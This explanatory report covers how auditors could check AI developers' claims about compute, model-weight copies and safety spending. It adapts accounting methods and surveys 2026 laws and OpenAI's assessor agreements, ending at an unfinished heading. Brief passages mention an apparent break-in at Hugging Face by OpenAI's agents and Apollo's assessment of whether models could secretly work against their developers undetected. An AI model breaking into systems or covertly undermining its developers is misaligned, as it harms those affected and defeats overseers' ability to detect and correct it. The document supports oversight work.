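# Auditing the compute, model weights and safety spending of AI developers

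## What does it mean to audit compute, model weights and safety spending?

Companies that develop large AI models make claims about how much computing they used and for what, where their trained models are and who can access them, and how much they spend on safety. Outsiders mostly have to take these claims on trust. In an audit, an independent examiner checks a claim against evidence and a stated standard, then reports a conclusion. Accountants have audited money and goods for well over a century, and several groups of researchers now want to apply the same discipline to AI developers, though this is still mostly a proposal. Some of the accountants' tools transfer easily, but others depend on features of cash and warehouse stock that computer files lack.

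### The three resources

*Compute* is the computation that AI chips carry out. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) or in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip available or in use for one hour. Chips can stand idle, so it matters whether a figure counts the hours they were available or the hours they were in use.

Compute is worth checking because it indicates the scale of what a developer is building. Even if a company doesn't disclose a new model, training it still takes many chips, a building to house them and electricity to run them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, the compute used to train the most capable models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The brief also gives practical reasons to start with compute: large clusters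 of chips are hard to hide, their output is measurable, their owners can stop others from using them, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. However, scale is only an indicator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define "frontier" AI by a model's capabilities rather than the computing power behind it, because they consider capabilities more directly relevant to risk.

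*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Together with the model's code they are enough to run it, so anyone who obtains a copy and has suitable chips can use the model without the developer's permission. The filters and monitoring that developers add to their public products are not part of the weights, so a thief can run the model without them. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have lost research-related intellectual property to theft, and they suspect there are many more undisclosed cases. A developer typically has many versions of the weights to protect, including checkpoints (copies saved during training) and variants for particular customers, and it may have placed a copy in a customer's own data centre.

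*Safety spending* is the money, staff time and compute that a developer says it devotes to making AI safe. For example, a company might pledge a tenth of its compute to safety research, but the public would not see the accounts behind the pledge. Brundage and colleagues accept that many frontier developers invest substantially in safety and security, but say that outsiders can see few details of how these companies build, test and safeguard their systems. It is also unclear what counts as safety spending. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so two honest accountants could classify her salary differently.

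### Audits, evaluations and internal audit

People in the field use several terms for checking on AI developers, and they don't all mean the same thing. Brundage and colleagues define an *evaluation* as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. They define *verification* as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and give a training compute figure as an example. An *audit* can involve both, but it is a systematic process that a qualified party carries out to give other people assurance.

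A model evaluation can show that a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, but not how many copies of that model exist. Verifying that one training run used the stated amount of compute does not rule out a second, undisclosed run. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to check one component correctly and then draw a conclusion about the whole company.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as a management function that reports directly to the company's board and is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information. The company may hire an outside firm to do it. This access is meant to make internal audit deeper and more continuous than most outside checks, but the company is still the client, and the public has no particular reason to rely on the result.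 Gomez and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assurance of AI developers was largely confined to narrow technical matters. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research tested models for dangerous capabilities or deceptive behaviour, and developers held standard security certifications. There was little evidence that anyone outside the companies checked company-wide controls.

### What an auditor tests

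An entry in a financial record implies several claims, which auditors separate and call *assertions*. For example, a ledger entry for a delivery van implies that the van exists, that the company has a right to it and that the amount is correct. The table below gives six assertions from a list by AUASB, the Australian body that sets auditing standards. The examples concern an imaginary developer with three records: a compute ledger (available chip-hours and the jobs that used them), a weight register (every authorised copy of the weights, its location and its custodian) and an account of safety spending.

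| Assertion | What it claims | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Listed items are real and recorded events happened | The register lists a copy of the weights in a certain data centre, and the copy is there |
| Completeness | Nothing that belongs in the record is missing | The ledger covers every training run, including the failed ones |
| Accuracy | The amounts are right | A job entered at 2 million chip-hours did not use 3 million |
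| Correct period (cut-off) | Events appear in the period when they happened | A run from 28 June to 5 July has its hours divided between two quarters |
| Classification | Items stand under the right heading | Work booked as safety research was not routine product testing |
| Rights | The company holds or controls what it lists | The developer has not sublet to another firm the chips it reports as its own capacity |

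Someone who wants to audit chip-hours can adapt this list. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, covers the same ground with five categories in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. It lets auditors use different categories if these are good enough to identify what could be wrong.

### The trouble with completeness

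Completeness is the hardest of the six to test. An auditor can test the others by starting with an entry and looking for the thing it describes, but an omitted training run has no entry.

Auditors have long treated completeness as a special case. An interpretation from 1986, which the PCAOB withdrew in 2010, explained that testing completeness means considering items improperly left out of the accounts, whereas the other assertions concern items that are in them. Management's written assurance that the accounts were complete was not enough, even if the auditor also thought well of the company's controls. The interpretation gave casinos and some charities as examples of organizations where the problem is especially bad, because they take in much of their revenue as cash. If nobody records the cash when it arrives, an auditor may find little evidence of it later, so much depends on the controls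 at the point where it comes in.

An auditor can look for omissions by reversing the direction of the test. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains this with sales. The auditor checks that recorded sales occurred by tracing entries in the sales ledger back to invoices and dispatch notes. To check that no sales are missing, the auditor starts from customer orders and checks that each one reached the ledger. Taking a larger sample from the ledger would not help, and PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, requires auditors looking for omissions to select from a source that contains the omitted items. For unrecorded purchases, that source might be the payments a company makes after the end of the year.

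The difficulty is therefore finding the other source. For compute, purchase invoices and power use could serve, since chips have to be bought and draw power whether or not anyone logs the job. A source for weights is harder to find, because a file can be copied without an invoice.

The incentive to leave things out also varies. A developer that wants to hide something will tend to understate its compute and the number of copies of its weights, so the main risk is to completeness. It may be tempted to overstate its safety spending, so the main risks there are to occurrence and classification. Completeness also matters whenever the claim is a share, because omitting other items from the total inflates the share. Suppose the developer with the one-tenth pledge records 100 million chip-hours in a year, 10 million of them for safety, and omits 25 million hours of product training. Its recorded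 share is 10%, but its true share is 8%.

### How much confidence, and about what

No audit produces certainty, but auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. The IAASB, the international standard-setter for auditors, explains in *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that an audit of financial statements gives *reasonable assurance*, while a review, which is less demanding, gives *limited assurance*. After an audit the accountant gives an opinion that the figures are fairly presented, whereas after a review the accountant typically reports only that nothing came to light to suggest they are wrong. The same two levels apply to sustainability reports. This is a useful precedent for AI because companies make claims in those reports about things, such as emissions, that cash accounts don't record.

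Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at the lowest level (AAL-1) takes a few weeks to a few months and examines a particular system, with limited access to internal information. Auditors typically have records of how a company allocates its compute starting at the second level, so a compute audit probably needs to be at that level or higher. Audits at the lower two levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. At the highest level, the auditor should be able to rule out deception on any scale that matters. Their January 2026 paper described the first level as achievable, expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026 given some investment, and judged the upper two not yet feasible.

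An auditor also has to decide which errors matter. An error is *material* if it is large or important enough to change what a reasonable user of the report would conclude. For money, auditors usually start with an amount. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor sets a "tolerable misstatement", the most an account can be wrong without making the statements as a whole materially wrong. A small error can also be material because of what it concerns. The 1986 text's companion guidance on business segments allowed for this, for instance when management has presented a small division as the company's future.

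That exception would matter a lot in an AI audit. Even one per cent of 100 million chip-hours is enough to run 1,000 chips for six weeks. For weights, it is hard to see what error could be tolerable, because one copy in the wrong hands is enough to run the model.

*Sampling* means testing some of the items to judge all of them. In PCAOB's worked example, an auditor picks every twentieth item from a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements totaling $3,000 in those 50. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole population. A projection well below the tolerable misstatement is reassuring, but one just below it is not, because the sample may by chance contain fewer errors than the rest. This risk is greater for smaller samples.

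Sampling should work fairly well for a compute ledger with many similar small jobs, if the auditor examines the few enormous training runs individually. Machine-readable logs may make sampling unnecessary, since the PCAOB lists automation among the situations in which auditors might test every item. Sampling is poor at finding rare but important items. If one of 1,000 storage servers holds an unregistered copy of the weights, a random check of 50 servers has a 5% chance of including it.

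The PCAOB's general rule is that evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and that evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. An outsider usually has less to gain from a false figure, and a company that wants to cheat would also have to corrupt records it does not control. Asking the company's staff is a legitimate procedure but never sufficient by itself. An outside document is less reliable if it passes through the company first, and an auditor who receives an electronic copy that way has to test whether anyone altered it, or test the controls that should prevent alteration.

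An auditor of an AI developer needs to check whether an outside source is both "knowledgeable" and "independent". An electricity supplier is independent of the developer, but it knows only how much power a building drew, not what computing jobs ran there. A cloud provider knows much more, but it is less independent if it owns a stake in the developer.

### Reconciling two records

Once an auditor has two records of the same thing, the next step is *reconciliation*, which means comparing them and explaining every difference. An everyday example is checking a company's cash book, where it records its own receipts and payments, against its bank statement. The figures below are invented.

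| Item, at 30 June | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance on the bank statement | $52,400 |
| Add a deposit of 30 June that the bank credited on 1 July | + $3,100 |
| Subtract cheques that the company has sent and nobody has cashed | − $4,700 |
| **Bank balance after adjustment** | **$50,800** |
| Balance in the cash book | $51,250 |
| Subtract a bank fee that the company has not yet entered | − $60 |
| **Cash book balance after adjustment** | **$51,190** |
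| **Residual** | **$390** |

Before adjustments, the bank balance is $1,150 higher than the cash book, and the three known adjustments more than close that gap. All three look harmless, because the deposit and the cheques reflect timing and the fee is a small omission from the cash book. The auditor should still check that the deposit and the cheques appear on the July statement, preferably a copy that comes directly from the bank.

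Even a perfect match between the two records would not rule out errors or omissions. Two errors of equal size in opposite directions cancel out, and a second bank account missing from both records would not affect the comparison, which is the completeness problem again.

After every known adjustment, the cash book still shows $390 more than the bank does. The size of the difference doesn't show its cause. A clerk may have entered a receipt twice, or somebody may have taken the money before it reached the bank. Swapping two digits in an entry always produces a difference divisible by nine, and 390 is not, so that common mistake can't be the whole explanation. When two sources of evidence disagree, the PCAOB requires the auditor to carry out whatever procedures are necessary to resolve the matter and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit.

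## Who can inspect these records today?

At the end of 2026, nobody outside a frontier developer has a general right to inspect its records of compute, model weights or safety spending. A few outsiders have narrower rights. EU officials can demand to know how much compute went into training a model. Accountants who audit a company before it lists its shares see what it paid for compute. Four research organisations can examine some of OpenAI's checkpoints. Illinois, unlike California and New York, has passed a law that requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Those audits start in 2028 and concern safety procedures, so an auditor will see records of compute, weights or spending only where the procedures depend on them.

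### The instruments and what they cover

The state laws apply mainly to *large frontier developers*. In Illinois and California, this means a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each such company to hire an independent third party every year from 1 January 2028. Two law firms' briefings, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, describe this requirement as the main difference from the laws in California and New York.

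*California SB 53* (2025), available from AGORA, requires large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but doesn't require anyone to audit that document. The governor signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary, and nothing in the text requires developers to hire such an organisation. The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the legal news site Mondaq.

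The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require annual audits nationwide. The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the most specific about compute. Article 53 obliges providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation includes the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's energy consumption. Under Article 91 the Commission can ask for further information, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its power to fine these providers began in August 2026.

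The last two arrangements are voluntary. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that November.

In the table below, "covered" means an outsider can inspect the record itself. "Partly covered" means an outsider can see some evidence relevant to the record, or the developer must publish something about it. The marks are judgements, and a few are close calls.

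| Instrument | Compute ledger | Weight register | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Partly covered: the auditor may need training totals to apply the 10²⁶ threshold (ss. 5, 10(d)(1)) | Partly covered: the auditor checks weight-security practices (s. 10(a)(7), 10(d)) | Not covered: no clause |
| California SB 53 | Not covered: compute appears only in the threshold (s. 22757.11(i)) | Partly covered: the developer publishes its weight-security practices (s. 22757.12(a)(7)) | Not covered: no clause |
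| California SB 813 | Not covered: audits are voluntary (s. 8898.4(a)(3)) | Not covered: same clause | Not covered: same clause |
| California AB 1405 | Not covered: the registry rules govern auditors | Not covered: same rules | Not covered: same rules |
| New York RAISE Act | Not covered: no audit duty | Partly covered: the published safety framework includes cybersecurity | Not covered: no audit duty |
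| EU AI Act | Partly covered: training compute for each model (Arts. 53 and 91, Annex XI) | Partly covered: cybersecurity duty for models with systemic risk (Arts. 55(1)(d) and 91) | Not covered: no clause |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Partly covered: as in Illinois, with access to records and systems (s. 4(c)(1)) | Partly covered: the auditor checks weight security (s. 4(a)(2)(G), 4(c)) | Not covered: the spending threshold has no separate safety amount (s. 2(4)) |
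| White House Accord | Not covered in the reported terms | Not covered in the reported terms | Not covered in the reported terms |
| OpenAI's agreements | Not covered: no compute records among the listed materials | Partly covered: selected checkpoints | Not covered: no spending records among the listed materials |
| Audit of a listed company's accounts | Partly covered: cost, but not use | Not covered | Not covered: accounting rules require no separate safety line |

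The EU entry for compute is the closest to "covered", since an official can ask for a figure. However, the developer supplies that figure, and it is for one model on the EU market. A compute ledger would also show failed runs, experiments and models the company keeps for internal use.

### What the auditors in Illinois will check

An auditor in Illinois will check compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff.

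The auditor will largely test the company against promises it wrote itself. If a developer's framework commits it to keeping a register of every copy of the weights, the auditor can ask for the register and compare it with what is on the storage servers. If the framework describes access controls only in general terms, there may be no register to ask for. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague.

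The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, in unredacted form. These could include some compute records, because the framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models, and an auditor can't tell which models those are without knowing how much compute each one took. That is an inference from the text, though, and a developer might reasonably reply that one total per model is enough. Those totals would give far less detail than a ledger of every job, and they would not help the auditor find a model missing from the list.

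California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under these definitions.

Incident reports could also provide evidence about weights, because a report of a theft would contradict a register that shows every copy in its place. But in California and Illinois, unauthorised access to weights or their theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a complete copy of a developer's best model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have no duty to report it under that clause. The FRONTIER Act has no injury condition and would give developers 72 hours to report any such theft.

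None of these laws gives auditors access to safety spending, but a false claim about it might still be illegal. California and Illinois both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced that a tenth of its compute goes to safety research but actually devoted a twentieth, the state could argue that the company had misled the public about its risk management. A court would have to agree that a budget counts as risk management, and both laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The federal bill is narrower because it prohibits only knowing inaccuracies in the reports developers publish about new models.

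### What the federal bill would add

The FRONTIER Act copies much of the Illinois audit clause, which refers to "materials", but adds access to records, personnel and systems. Under the bill, an auditor checking a company's resources could query the job scheduler or the storage system directly instead of relying on documents the company hands over.

A "very large" developer would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. A developer is "very large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access, so readers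 would learn if the developer had withheld compute records.

The spending thresholds would make companies near them add up what they spend on AI development. An auditor couldn't tell from that total how much went to safety, because the definition combines "security, or evaluation" with training and fine-tuning. A company could halve its evaluation budget, spend the savings on training and report the same total.

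If Congress passed the bill, it would probably displace the state audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that section 9 would stop states from imposing their own transparency, third-party auditing and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk, and it names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws targeted. A federal audit might then replace the first Illinois audit before it happens.

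### Access by agreement

The White House Accord commits its signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. When reviewing internal controls, the auditor might well ask how a company protects its model weights, but the reported terms give the auditor no specific right to see where copies of the weights are kept or to inspect records of compute or spending.

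OpenAI's agreements are more concrete. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. Depending on their task, assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff, according to a company list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says the work also supports its commitments under the Accord.

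Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes the newsletter thezvi, has collected the terms for each organisation:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. Its access includes selected checkpoints and records of interventions during training.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, a form of training in which the model improves by trial and error. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within it. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreeing the scope.
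- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, although it will publish some of them.

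With this access, an evaluator can confirm that a checkpoint in a weight register exists, but not that the register is complete, since running one checkpoint doesn't reveal who holds other copies. Evaluators can check even less about compute. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with the computing power they need for their tests, but its list of materials doesn't include records of how it used its own computing power. This matters for METR's assignment because "our largest run to date" is a claim about compute, and METR would need a list of the other runs to check it. Under the published terms, METR has to accept OpenAI's word about which run is the largest.

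The main dispute is whether the agreements fulfil Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes them and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he argues that the agreements provide nothing like employee-level access, because the engagements are short, the assessors can't see the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He regards this check as the evaluators' main function, and it is also the subject of the Illinois audits.

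Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed think the company is retreating from the pledge. All three were closely involved in METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it publicly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode considers METR's scope extremely narrow, but thinks the agreements are reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

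OpenAI replies that it drew up the procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. It adds that the field has no standard terms yet, and that this is a first phase, with longer embedded engagements to follow. The agreements as written are hard to reconcile with the pledge, so the critics seem right that this is less than Altman promised. Once the terms of the next phase are public, it should be clearer whether OpenAI is backing away from the pledge or starting slowly.

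### What a financial audit covers

Accountants have the best legal access to a developer's compute bills. Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, usually Form S-1, that includes audited accounts. The auditor's opinion covers the financial statements and their notes, which show what the company owns and owes, its income and expenses, and its cash flows. Figures for part of a year can be unaudited, and the opinion doesn't cover the pages describing the company's business and risks, though investors can still sue over false statements there.

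Anthropic, for example, reported in its S-1 that it spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, against revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's review of the filing for thezvi. It spent more than that on computing capacity in the first half of 2026. It also owes around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years under cloud computing agreements, most of which it can't cancel.

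An auditor can test an expense like the $7.3 billion by comparing the ledger with contracts, invoices and bank payments, asking the cloud provider to confirm the amounts, and checking that December costs haven't been recorded in January. Financial auditors are also used to looking for missing expenses, because a company about to sell shares would like its profits to look higher. This makes the accounts a stronger check for omissions than anything in the AI laws, since even a secret training run on rented chips would produce a bill.

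A developer that rents 10,000 chips for a month owes the same amount whether it trains a new model on them, runs safety tests or leaves them idle. Anthropic's commitments, for example, include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, which it has to pay "regardless of actual usage". An auditor can confirm that Anthropic owes this money without learning what it uses the chips for.

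The amount of money doesn't determine the amount of compute either. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, $7.3 billion would buy 3.65 billion chip-hours, but at $4 it would buy half as many. Real contracts mix several kinds of chip at different prices and may include storage and networking. If a developer owns some of its chips, it records them as an asset and spreads their cost over several years, so the expense in a given year may have little to do with how much the chips were used.

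Materiality is another problem, because investors can tolerate errors that would matter a great deal in a compute audit. At $2 per chip-hour, 1% of the $7.3 billion would pay for 36.5 million chip-hours, or more than 4,000 chips running continuously for a year.

Company accounts normally separate the cost of serving customers from research and development, and the auditor tests whether expenses are under the right heading. For an AI developer, this could help to distinguish compute used to answer customers' questions from compute used to train new models. But accounting rules don't require companies to divide research and development spending between making models safer and making them more capable.

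None of this is a defect in financial auditing, which is meant to inform investors. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was more than $80 billion, of which $72 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Investors need to understand that $72 billion, but it has nothing to do with how many chips the company ran.

### Who pays the auditor, and what the public sees

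Under all the American audit schemes, the developer may pay its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits. Under the Illinois law, neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. California's SB 813 allows payment at reasonable market rates on the same condition. Under AB 1405, auditors on the state registry can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. They also can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, according to a bill summary from CalMatters.

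These rules deal with the crudest forms of influence. But there are very few large frontier developers, so an audit firm that loses one as a client may still lose a large part of its income. The Illinois law also leaves "financial interest" undefined. Owning shares in the developer presumably counts, but it is less clear whether selling it consulting services or building a business on its models does. AB 1405 covers such ties better because it includes business relationships, but it applies only to registered auditors. The federal bill would go furthest by requiring a verifier to disclose its sources of funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry before it could get a licence.

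That licence would come with controversial protection from lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without some such protection, the possible damages might make it hard to find anyone willing to do the work. But the threat of a lawsuit is one of the things that keeps financial auditors careful.

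Goodfire is an example of how hard it is to be independent in a small field. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He says its assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may be useful, and declining the offer counts in Goodfire's favour, but anyone who wants assurance about OpenAI has less reason to rely on Goodfire because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

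An independent auditor may still lack the skills to audit resources. Illinois requires the auditor to have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but the law doesn't mention expertise in hardware, storage or cost accounting, all of which an audit of resources would need. An auditor who meets the requirement may be very good at judging an evaluation but not know how to read a data centre's job logs.

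A developer in Illinois must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The clause on access for the state's emergency agency and attorney general also refers to a redacted report, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than the public does. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could demand a licensed verifier's unredacted report and ask for a review of any redaction they considered too broad.

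OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce are private contracts, and their terms vary. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

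The dismissed researchers object that this structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants to. The rule about conversations has some justification, because financial auditors can't rely on staff remarks alone either. But a financial auditor who hears something worrying can look for the records, whereas Apollo can do so only within the access it has agreed with OpenAI.

These redaction rules would be hard to apply to resource records. The number of chips a developer has and how it divides them between projects could plausibly be trade secrets, and a list of where its weights are stored would help someone steal them. An auditor could still publish a conclusion without the underlying figures, such as that the ledger's total is correct to within 2%. Readers couldn't check that conclusion themselves, so it would matter more who chose and paid the auditor.

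## How do auditors keep track of goods and dangerous materials?

Auditors have checked goods in warehouses for decades, and inspectors have done the same for uranium and plutonium in nuclear plants. Both compare a record of what should be there with what is there. Goods usually come in units that people can count, but nuclear material often comes as powder or liquid, so inspectors have to measure it and allow for measurement error. Nobody yet audits all of an AI developer's resources. An auditor who did would need both methods, to count the chips and to measure how much they are used.

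### Dividing the work

A basic protection against theft is to divide the work so that nobody can both take something and hide the loss. Accountants call this *separation of duties*. One person authorises purchases and shipments, another has custody of the goods, and a third keeps the records.

At a company that sells servers, a storekeeper who also keeps the stock records could take a server home and record it as scrapped. If a colleague keeps the records instead, the stolen server stays on the list, and the next count should reveal that it is missing. Separating the two jobs fails as a control if the storekeeper and her colleague collude, or if a senior manager can overrule them both.

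*Three-way matching* applies the same idea to purchases. Suppose the company's purchasing department orders 100 servers at $30,000 each. Warehouse staff sign a delivery note for the 96 that arrive, and the supplier sends an invoice for 100. Before anyone pays, a clerk compares the order, the delivery note and the invoice, and finds that the invoice is $120,000 too high. Because the three documents come from different people, a purchasing manager who wants to pay a friend's company for goods that never arrive needs somebody in the warehouse to sign for them. An auditor can test the control by repeating the comparison for a sample of payments.

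Matching records would be good evidence of how many chips an AI developer has bought. But a delivery note from March doesn't show that the chips are still in the building in December, so someone also has to inspect the building.

### Attending the count

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2510*, American auditors must watch their clients count their stock, and an auditor who gives an opinion without doing so bears the burden of justifying it. The PCAOB adopted this standard on an interim basis in 2003. The international equivalent is ISA 501. The British and Irish version, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501* (2009), requires the auditor to attend the count whenever stock is material, unless this is impracticable. The Australian version, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 501 Audit Evidence* (2023), conforms with the international paragraphs on stock.

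The company's staff do most of the counting. The auditor reads the counting instructions, watches whether staff follow them, inspects the goods and recounts some. Good instructions require staff to account for every count sheet, including the unused ones, so that nobody can add or lose a page. They also explain how to identify damaged goods and goods that belong to someone else.

Controlling the movement of goods during the count is especially important. If a lorry takes 50 servers from one warehouse to another overnight, staff could count them at both. The auditor can prevent this by having both warehouses counted at the same time, or by stopping all deliveries until the count is over.

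Auditors inspecting goods need to check inside the boxes, which may be empty or contain an older and cheaper model. Even then, as the FRC points out, inspection shows that goods exist but not necessarily who owns them. A developer could show an auditor a hall full of chips that belong to a cloud provider, so the auditor would also need the contracts and invoices.

As with sales records, the auditor tests in both directions, checking the count sheets against the shelves to catch invented entries and the shelves against the count sheets to catch unlisted goods.

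This solves the completeness problem inside the warehouse, but the auditor can only pick from shelves that the company has shown her. If a developer keeps chips in a second building and doesn't mention it, inspecting the first one won't reveal them. She needs a list of premises from another source, such as leases or electricity bills.

Some companies keep a *perpetual inventory*, a running record that they update with every delivery and shipment. If a company keeps this record well and regularly compares it with physical counts, the PCAOB lets the auditor observe counts during the year or after it ends. A company may also count a statistical sample if the auditor is satisfied that the method gives substantially the same result as a full count. An auditor who isn't satisfied with the company's counts can't rely on testing the accounting records alone and must always make or observe some physical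 counts.

The PCAOB also warns that observation is evidence only about the moment it takes place, and that people may work differently when watched. A count with no discrepancies on the day of the visit is therefore weak evidence of how the warehouse operates for the rest of the year.

The FRC accepts danger to the auditor as a reason for missing a stock count, but not general inconvenience, and an auditor can't skip a necessary procedure merely because it is difficult or expensive. If she can't attend, she has to find other evidence, such as documents showing that the company later sold particular items it had bought before the count. If she can't find enough evidence, she must modify her opinion so that readers know about the gap. Under a similar rule for AI audits, a developer couldn't refuse a site visit and still get a clean report.

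### From the count to the reporting date

Companies often count their stock on a quieter day than the last day of the financial year. The auditor then has to *roll forward* the count by adding what arrived between the two dates and subtracting what left. Here are some invented figures for the server company, which counted its stock on 12 December and reports on 31 December.

| Step | Servers |
|---|---|
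| Counted on 12 December | 1,240 |
| Add deliveries received from 13 to 31 December | + 300 |
| Subtract shipments to customers from 13 to 31 December | − 410 |
| **Expected on 31 December** | **1,130** |
| Company's stock record on 31 December | 1,150 |
| **Difference** | **20** |

If the count takes place after the reporting date, the auditor *rolls back* instead, subtracting deliveries made since that date and adding back shipments. For example, a count of 1,060 on 10 January, after 150 deliveries and 220 shipments in the new year, also implies 1,130 on 31 December.

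A roll-forward relies on accurate records of stock coming in and going out, so the FRC makes the choice of when to count depend on how well the company controls changes in its stock. If physical counts repeatedly differ from the perpetual inventory, those controls may not be working, and counting closer to the reporting date would be safer.

Cutoff could explain the missing 20 servers, if someone entered a shipment in the wrong period. The auditor checks this by noting the numbers of the last delivery and shipping documents before the reporting date, then looking at how the company recorded deliveries and shipments just before and after that date. Suppose a lorry left with 20 servers on the evening of 31 December, and the warehouse entered the shipment on 2 January. If the sales department had already recorded the sale in December, the accounts would count the servers twice, as stock and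 as money a customer owes, and the company would look richer than it is even though nobody had stolen anything.

A new auditor has a harder job because she can't go back and observe last year's stock count. The PCAOB allows her to accept the earlier stock figure if she is satisfied with the current one and runs appropriate tests, such as checking past transactions, reviewing old count records and seeing whether profit margins look plausible. The first auditor of an AI developer's resources would face the same problem, because many training runs would already be over.

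### Asking someone outside the company

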